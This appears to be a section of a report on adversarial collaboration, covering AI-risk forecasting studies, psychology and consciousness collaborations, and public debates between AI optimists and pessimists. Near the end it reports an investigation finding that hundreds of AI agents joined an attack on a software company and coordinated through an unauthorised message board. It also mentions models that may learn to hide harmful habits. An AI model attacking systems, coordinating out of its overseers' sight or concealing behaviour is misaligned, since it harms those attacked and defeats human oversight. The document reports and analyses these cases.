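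The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Concerned participants replied that past cases are a poor guide to a technology with no real precedent. The sceptics' distrust of theory may explain why they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system before they worried much more.

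When asked what it would imply if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, participants drew opposite conclusions. Ten would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Those who would worry less thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while those who would worry more thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. Both views had supporters among the sceptics and among the concerned experts.

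Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups have fundamentally different worldviews. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is based on their reading of what participants wrote and on whose opinions each group trusted. They didn't measure worldviews separately or test whether the same people disagree in the same way about other subjects. They list this among the questions for future research.

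### Objections to the study

The study had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same eight weeks without talking to the other side, so nobody can say how much of the concerned group's five-point fall came from discussion. The release of GPT-4 makes the effect of discussion even harder to isolate, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Neither problem much weakens the main result that the groups remained far apart. The participants who mentioned policy news had moved towards the sceptics, so the news probably made the discussion look more persuasive than it was.

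With only eleven people on each side, one or two unusual answers can shift a median. The researchers kept the groups small to give each participant more attention. They checked how much chance might have affected the rankings, and often couldn't tell whether one crux was better than another. The concerned group's top questions, including those about METR and the alignment researchers, were among the few that kept their rank in this check.

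Recruitment through Open Philanthropy was partly a response to the complaint that the tournament had lacked experts who could argue well for AI risk. But the concerned group may therefore share its funder's way of thinking, and the results may not apply to everyone who worries about AI. The selection of sceptics matters at least as much, because nine of the eleven were generalist forecasters. The study therefore provides little evidence about how AI researchers who doubt the risk would fare against concerned colleagues. Such researchers might have raised technical objections that a generalist wouldn't know about.

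A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who largely shared the concerned group's views, objected to the focus on extinction. The commenter thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The researchers had partly allowed for this by asking about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The sceptics' figure was ten times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so the strict definition matters, but most of the disagreement remained.

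The same commenter found it unclear whether the question about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world included cases where people willingly followed the advice of trustworthy AI systems or gradually merged with machines. Some participants also didn't regard such a change as necessarily bad. The 405-year gap between the groups' answers may therefore partly reflect different interpretations of the question.

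It is also doubtful that a single number can represent what people think about such remote events. Many participants said they had little confidence in their forecasts, and their answers could change greatly after more thought. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these events would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe to 37%. In a version that people spent an hour on, the median was 17%, below the group's original forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

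Conditional forecasts may be particularly unreliable, because people can be wrong about how they would react. The concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but within weeks several had lowered those forecasts substantially because politicians had started to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues note this inconsistency, which weakens the case for treating a predicted change of mind as a commitment.

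The smallest probabilities are the hardest to take literally. Someone who believed that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion should expect at most a one in ten million chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Claire started at one in a billion, but by the end of the study no participant was below one in a million. Unless Claire was the sceptic who had made a typing error, this forecast rose at least a thousandfold in two months. By Claire's own figures, a rise that large had at most a one in a thousand chance of happening.

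## Adversarial collaboration in the sciences

The participants in the 2023 AI study could only forecast events and wait for the outcomes, in most cases until 2030. Psychologists who disagree can often design a test together and run it fairly soon, so their adversarial collaborations can show how well the method works under better conditions.

### Kahneman's protocol

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, disliked the way scientists usually argue, with a critique, a reply and an answer to the reply. In 2003 he complained about the needless acrimony of disputes that follow no structure or standards, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025). He had already tried an alternative, in which Barbara Mellers arbitrated his dispute with Ralph Hertwig (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, 2001).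 The three believed their method was new, but Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988, and the three had to apologise to them in an *Erratum* (2001).

Their protocol has eight steps:

1. Before writing a critique of someone's work, consider proposing a joint study. If the disagreement is deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains beforehand how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes all this down.
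3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the first study.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more experiment.
5. Agree to publish a single paper together. If the sides still disagree at the end, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the freedom to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
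7. Work quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

The second step closely resembles double crux, except that a third person keeps a record and somebody then runs the test. The sixth step makes it harder for participants to avoid an unwelcome result by withdrawing.

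Kahneman and Hertwig were arguing about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. In earlier experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people thought Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

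Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description and the wording was clear. "Bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group, just as someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only the colleagues who are also friends, so he proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted this but predicted that people would still make the mistake.

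Mellers gave each description to a different group of students. Their average estimates, out of 100 women, were:

| Description | Experiment 1: one unrelated category to judge as well | Experiment 2: no other categories | Experiment 3: five unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| The old wording, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Hertwig's wording, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

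Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated category, high school teachers, and the mistake vanished with his wording. Kahneman proposed adding five categories and having students rank them first, and the mistake came back. Nobody had expected the two wordings to give the same result in two experiments and different results in the third.

Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes avoid judging by resemblance. They never agreed on how much the wording mattered. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say so.

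Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) later repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*. People again made the mistake about Linda, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation, but people showed no sign of the mistake with a second character, James. The joint study had therefore made the dispute more precise but had not ended it.

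### What participants say about it

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars from 18 adversarial collaborations. Replies came from 29 of them, including three arbiters, representing 13 projects. Tetlock and Clark have taken part in such projects and argued publicly for the method, so they were hardly neutral, but some of their findings are unflattering to it.

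About 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they hadn't. The remaining 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The 34% figure may make the method look more persuasive than it is, because scholars were asked whether either side had changed its beliefs and could answer yes if only their opponent had.

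Many apparently meant something like that. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough, and nobody thought the results favoured the other side's theory over their own. If some of these projects had a winner, they also had a loser, but no respondent reported losing. Isch and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that the losers didn't reply or that they replied but don't think they lost.

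The scholars were more positive about the experience. Most found the project harder than their other work, largely because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method before collecting any data. Yet they most often reported no personal conflict. The arbiters, who described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads, may have helped. Most participants rated the finished work above their other publications, and none rated it below. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of these had reservations, such as wanting to choose the opponent very carefully.

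These answers suffer from survivorship bias, because all 29 scholars came from projects that had led to a publication or nearly had. The researchers did find one project whose members had given up and published separate papers, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. If half of all pairs fell out and quit while the other half finished on good terms, a survey of the finishers would find almost no conflict. Nobody knows the real proportion, because abandoned projects rarely leave a public record.

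The quality ratings have another weakness because the scholars were rating their own work. Isch and colleagues recommend questioning people before and after a collaboration and finding a more objective measure of quality.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman's best-known success with the method came more than twenty years after Linda. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had found that happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. They used more than 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy or sad for much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their smartphones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale, and collected 1.7 million answers.

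Killingsworth and Kahneman asked Mellers to help them find out how both could be right. According to *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), Kahneman began by accepting that the smartphone data were the better measure, and Killingsworth by accepting that the levelling-off was real and should appear somewhere in those data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority. By their own account, the guess was correct but the reasoning behind it was flawed.

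To test it, they compared percentiles of happiness instead of averages. At each level of income, they took the score that separated the least happy 15% of people from everyone else, and measured how steeply it rose with the logarithm of income, a scale on which every doubling counts equally. The slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which neither side had predicted.

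Both original papers contained a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but could not tell fairly happy people from very happy ones, so they had in effect measured unhappiness and described it as happiness. People with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum score on the positive questions, which left little room for higher scores. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the levelling-off among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest partly cancelled out.

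This is about as good as adversarial collaboration gets, because both sides changed their minds and the new account explains the old results better than either original account did. But the effect they argued over is small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. Deaton took no part, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.

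The paper's subtitle, "A conflict resolved", also overstates what the paper achieved. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object that Killingsworth and colleagues open by asking whether larger incomes make people happier, although their data only compare different people at one time. Suppose money cures worries about debt but not grief. The least happy 15% of people on low incomes might then be mostly in debt, and the least happy 15% of rich people mostly bereaved. Comparing the two groups would not show what a pay rise would do for anyone in either. Killingsworth and colleagues had added a disclaimer to this effect, but they also wrote that the suffering of the unhappy group diminishes as income increases. The two sides had agreed on how to describe the data but left their original question open, perhaps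 because neither had a reason to challenge an assumption they shared.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, Cogitate, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is essential to this process.

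Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance which results would count as passes and failures. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded each person's brain activity with one of three methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients.

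Each theory did well on some predictions and badly on others:

- What the person is seeing: from electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, and from prefrontal electrodes with about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. But the prefrontal recordings revealed little or nothing about which way a face was turned, although the viewer plainly saw it. This counted against workspace theory.
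- How long the activity lasts: workspace theory predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. Some activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted.
- Which areas work in step: integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found only brief synchronisation.

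The two sides agreed on passes and failures but not on a verdict. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test, and a separate claim about where in the brain the process happens, which the study did test. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that a theorist could give up the claim about location and keep the core. The choice of measure was also open to dispute. Neither theory passed on the agreed measure of synchronisation. Because that measure is sensitive to noise, the researchers then tried a second one and found links with the prefrontal cortex at the time workspace theory predicted.

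*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

Still, Cogitate produced strong new criticism of both theories through tests their own supporters had approved. Critics working alone would have found it harder to get the same results taken seriously.

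### When agreed tests miss the point

Opponents can also agree on a test that matters little to either of them. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a plan for experiments within another collaboration on consciousness. An experiment can distinguish between theories only if each makes a prediction about it. Researchers looking for such an experiment may end up testing something that isn't central to any of the theories, such as a particular neural response.

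Their own experiment has a related problem. The theory they want to test holds that people's conscious experience changes only when they actively sample the world, for instance by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. Stopping all such activity would test this directly, but it might leave the person unconscious, so the researchers will test a weaker claim. They will make a visible target fade from awareness and measure whether it reappears sooner when people move their eyes towards it than when the picture moves and their eyes stay still. The two rival theories predict either the same result or no difference, neither with much confidence. If the target does reappear sooner, that will be only weak evidence against them.

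Robinson and colleagues hope to reduce the problem by running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and by recording how confident each side is in every prediction. A failed prediction then counts more against a theory if its supporters were sure the prediction would hold. They also ask readers to withhold judgement until all the experiments are finished.

AI disputes invite the same drift. Ana and Ben's test for hidden faults, for example, would have left them still disagreeing about catastrophe.

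### Amateurs, and help from AI

Scott Alexander tried a version of the method with amateurs in contests on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2018 and 2019. Pairs of readers who disagreed about a question reviewed the published evidence and wrote a joint essay. The four finalists in 2018 covered compulsory childhood vaccination, gender transition in children, schooling for advanced pupils, and whether Islam is compatible with liberal democracy. The eight finalists in 2019 included essays on eating meat, circumcision, whether automation would cause an economic crisis, and whether people should colonise space to reduce existential risk.

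The contests suggest that opponents without professional reputations at stake can write a shared account of a heated subject. But the finished essays have the same limitation as the survey, because pairs who quarrelled or lost interest produced no essay. The pairs also reviewed existing evidence instead of gathering new evidence, so they had no result that either side had agreed beforehand to accept.

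Finding the exact point of disagreement takes a lot of work, and some researchers have used AI for part of it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the group is also a minority where they live. Large language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments, which the human researchers then refined. Two experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

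Mellers and colleagues note that they did not compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the models may have contributed little to the agreement. The camps had a narrow question and a direct way to answer it, which might have been enough for them to agree. The models may have helped most by making it easier to start and by seeming impartial to both camps.

### What AI risk disputes lack

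The disputes over happiness and minority faces ended in more agreement than the one over consciousness. This seems to be because the opponents in those two disputes were arguing about something they could measure directly, and they accepted the measurement. The consciousness researchers had to get from brain recordings to a general theory through assumptions that either side could later revise. Better arbiters or more data don't explain the difference, since Cogitate, the consciousness collaboration, had large shared datasets and took great care over neutrality.

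That weakness is worse in arguments about AI catastrophe. Researchers can supply a neutral arbiter fairly easily, and Rosenberg and colleagues moderated their participants' discussions, although some sceptics might doubt an arbiter's neutrality if the money came from a funder worried about AI. Common data are much harder to find, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and the two camps disagree about which past events resemble one. There is also no quick test. Kahneman's protocol calls for speed because delay creates discord, and a forecast for 2100 means waiting more than seventy years.

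Scientific opponents also often discover that each theory holds under different conditions. Hertwig was right when students judged one category alone and Kahneman when they judged several, and income stops mattering for some people but not for others. An arbiter told Isch and colleagues that both sides usually turn out to be "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". Sceptical and concerned forecasters cannot settle their disagreement this way, because a catastrophe by 2100 will either happen or not.

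A sceptic and a concerned researcher could follow all eight steps on a smaller question, such as whether safety training removes a harmful habit from a model or only teaches the model to hide it. The answer may well depend on the model and the kind of training, and researchers can run that experiment now. The second step would be the hardest, because each would have to state in advance how far the result would move their forecast of catastrophe, and the sceptic might expect it to make almost no difference.

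## Public exchanges between AI optimists and pessimists

Most public arguments about AI risk follow looser rules than Kahneman's protocol. Opponents answer each other's essays or debate in front of an audience, usually without first agreeing what evidence would count. These exchanges leave a public record of what each side predicted and conceded, but nobody can tell what either side would have believed without them.

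### Two early arguments about sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might become vastly superhuman within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many organisations to advance together, copying and trading improvements as they had in earlier economic revolutions. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and still disagreed.

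Yudkowsky and Hanson hadn't agreed on a test of their views, so new evidence didn't settle much. When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying human games, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view and Hanson disagreed. Since then, several large companies have stayed fairly close together at the frontier, which fits Hanson's picture better, but they got there with the kind of general methods Yudkowsky's picture favours, which learn many skills at once.

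In late 2021, Yudkowsky had a series of long written conversations with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other researchers, who all took AI risk seriously but were less pessimistic than he was. Ngo questioned whether an AI clever enough to do valuable research would have to be dangerous, while Yudkowsky thought the ability to find powerful plans was dangerous in itself. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

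Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement about the next few years, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now lean towards Yudkowsky by about two to one, at least on the speed of progress in mathematics. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, and the 2025 systems did not solve that year's hardest problem. Neither result is strong evidence about whether AI will take over suddenly.

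### The debates of 2025

Two rival accounts of the future of AI appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 it is superintelligent, which Kokotajlo defines as better than the best humans at every relevant mental task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades.

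Kapoor and Narayanan don't consider themselves sceptics about AI, since they expect it to have profound effects. They decline to put a number on the risk of catastrophe because they think there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate one.

Kokotajlo debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland debated Kapoor. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already appeared together on Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), whose hosts were looking for common ground. They argued at greater length in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025).

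Narayanan described four steps between an invention and its effects on society. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn this into products, people learn to use them, and businesses, laws and customs adapt, which is the slowest step. He also argued that most work is more like writing than like chess. Computers beat people at chess because they can calculate more, but a writer's main limits are knowledge of the world and how persuasive any text can be, so extra calculation wouldn't help much.

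Kokotajlo replied that AIs doing research can work around many such limits if there are enough of them and they think fast enough. His team had estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI could slightly outperform the best human researchers. One of their methods started with AI researchers who think 30 times faster than people. In each hour of their thinking time, these researchers would have only a thirtieth of the usual computing power for experiments, so the team had asked people at AI companies how much having less computing power would slow them down, and reduced the figure of 30 accordingly.

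For the wider economy, he compared SpaceX with Boeing. SpaceX seems to get things done about five times faster, so he saw no reason to think the best human organisations were close to the maximum possible speed. If superintelligent AI were faster than those organisations by a similar factor, it might transform the economy in about a year.

Narayanan objected that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. A hospital with a very fast surgeon still has to do everything else at the usual pace. His objection holds arithmetically when the other parts are large. If AI does half of a job 25 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job still takes 52% of the original time. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could often find another way of doing the slow half.

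They also disagreed about politics. Narayanan distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, and he thinks companies and governments can withhold power. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction but expected AI companies to persuade the government to hand over control for fear of losing to China. Narayanan worried that *AI 2027* might encourage this race with China. Kokotajlo admitted that this was his greatest concern about the scenario and would probably be the reason if he regretted it on his deathbed.

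Midway through the debate, one of the hosts complained that Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed so much that it was hard to see where they differed. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence soon and didn't think it would transform the economy quickly even if it came. Narayanan confirmed this, which showed that Kokotajlo understood at least the basics of his position.

They also came close to a double crux on how much time is left before superintelligence. Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if it were another 15 years away, because researchers would have time to work out how to align and control it. Narayanan said that if AI's abilities accelerated massively and research on controlling it didn't, "then yeah, then we're in a bad place". Neither changed his forecast during the debate.

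### Why the written exchange went worse

The AI 2027 team published a long critique in the summer of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six claims:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- There are strict speed limits on AI progress.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
- People can control AI safely without aligning it.
- Policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks.
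- There is no need to prepare for distant risks yet.

On the fifth, the team compared AI with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. The team thought policymakers should have acted on their best guess.

On the first, they argued that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. They said hospitals might take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but cited a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models,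 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

The two teams therefore disagreed about the present as well as the future. They were partly measuring different things. For example, a doctor who uses ChatGPT to check a treatment plan once a month counts as a user in one kind of survey but adds little to a measure of daily use. In principle, better data could settle the disagreement about the present much sooner than one about superintelligence. But Kapoor and Narayanan thought each side was growing more certain of its interpretation as more data came out.

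Kapoor and Narayanan treated the critique as Alexander's. They chose not to answer it point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them and expected to do the same in reply. He had said a key disagreement was whether AI would start to improve itself in a rapid loop. This was not a crux for Kapoor and Narayanan. They thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lay outside the technology, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

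The AI 2027 team kept asking Kapoor and Narayanan for a rival scenario of the world in 2035 or 2045, and regarded the lack of one as a weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the answer depended too much on choices that people had not yet made. Their position is reasonable, but it makes them harder to prove wrong.

They were also skeptical of the many attempts to find a middle position. In their view, each account depends on its own understanding of how technology affects society, so anyone who picks claims from both may contradict themselves. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues had likewise attributed the disagreement in their study to different worldviews.

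Kapoor and Narayanan preferred moderated conversations and had had eight to ten of them in the past year. Each side could ask for clarification immediately, and people were less afraid to ask stupid questions because the conversation was private until someone edited it. This is only a participant's impression, but the forecaster in the 2022 tournament similarly kept wanting to set up calls.

### The joint article

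In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, then drafted a statement that both teams rewrote until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

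They list eleven points of agreement, several of which concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. On most of these points, the joint article also records what remains in dispute:

| Both teams agree | AI 2027 authors | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | It will need slow feedback from the real world |
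| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | People will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | These flaws will probably be gone within 10 years | They will last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will soon matter more than any other technology | It will spread gradually and leave people plenty to do |
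| Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Other controls will fail against superhuman AI | Other controls will help to manage the effects |
| A secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous | AI that improves itself could cause such a leap | A lack of real-world data and other obstacles could prevent it |

The other four points are about policy. Both teams would keep current AI from controlling critical systems, require AI developers to be open about their safety measures, and have independent auditors examine advanced models. They also want governments to employ more people who understand AI, and think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good.

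Both sides made real concessions. The AI 2027 team accepted that AI had been a normal technology so far, and Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that strong AGI within ten years would mean their framework had failed. But the teams seem mostly to have discovered that they already agreed, so the debates probably didn't cause these concessions. In the Bankless debate, for example, when Narayanan said 2027 would look much like 2025, Kokotajlo replied that he had always thought so too.

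Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, had moved a little closer to their opponents. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Kokotajlo had also conceded to Narayanan that his 2021 predictions, which had been very accurate about the technology, were mostly wrong about its effects on society.

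### How the predictions have fared

As of October 2026, the forecast about benchmarks looks accurate. The two teams had thought AI might master even ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The best AI model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

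Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about what benchmarks measure have also held up fairly well. The joint article named SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the most widely used version was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because some of the problems had been in models' training data.

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but that already looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors, and people may disagree about whether mathematics counts as science or how independently the model worked. Still, both teams may have been wrong, and if so, their agreement made the forecast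 look safer than it was.

They had also agreed that AI wouldn't operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. METR's August 2026 investigation of the 11 to 13 July attack on the software company Hugging Face found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. Whether three days is a long period is debatable, but "mostly a tool" describes these agents poorly.

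In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan made a bolder prediction of their own, that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result counts against the prediction but isn't decisive, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

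The central dispute, over AI that automates AI research, remains open. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

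A reader of the joint article had asked about a similar case, in which AI did 60 to 70% of the work of AI research and people still supplied the creative ideas. The reader wanted to know whether that would be enough to set off the rapid improvement described in *AI 2027*. The two teams hadn't agreed on an answer, but they said they were working together on measures that would show early which future was coming.

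### What audiences took away

Debaters usually know the other side's arguments already, but many in the audience don't, so a debate that changes neither speaker's mind might still persuade listeners. Audience votes are poor evidence of whether this happens. By Hanson's count, the Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the 2011 debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the result could have changed without anyone switching sides.

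The result of the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 is similarly doubtful. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The organisers reported that support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. But problems with the electronic voting delayed the final count, and different people may have voted before and after the debate, so a change of three percentage points is too small to mean much.

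Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did better by matching each person's answers. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the danger. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded.

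Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, taking the middle of each range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 chose the same range again. The effect depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
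| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event clearly moved newcomers more than people who knew the arguments well. This doesn't show that it persuaded undecided people, because newcomers' initial estimates were about as high as everyone else's. The fall in the experts' estimates came from only two people, who had rated their own expertise.

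The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who choose to hear an author argue that AI will kill everyone are fairly like-minded, and hearing more arguments for the side they already favour commonly leads to group polarization. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to report more concern after the talk. Soares was the main speaker and an author of the study, which is another reason for caution.

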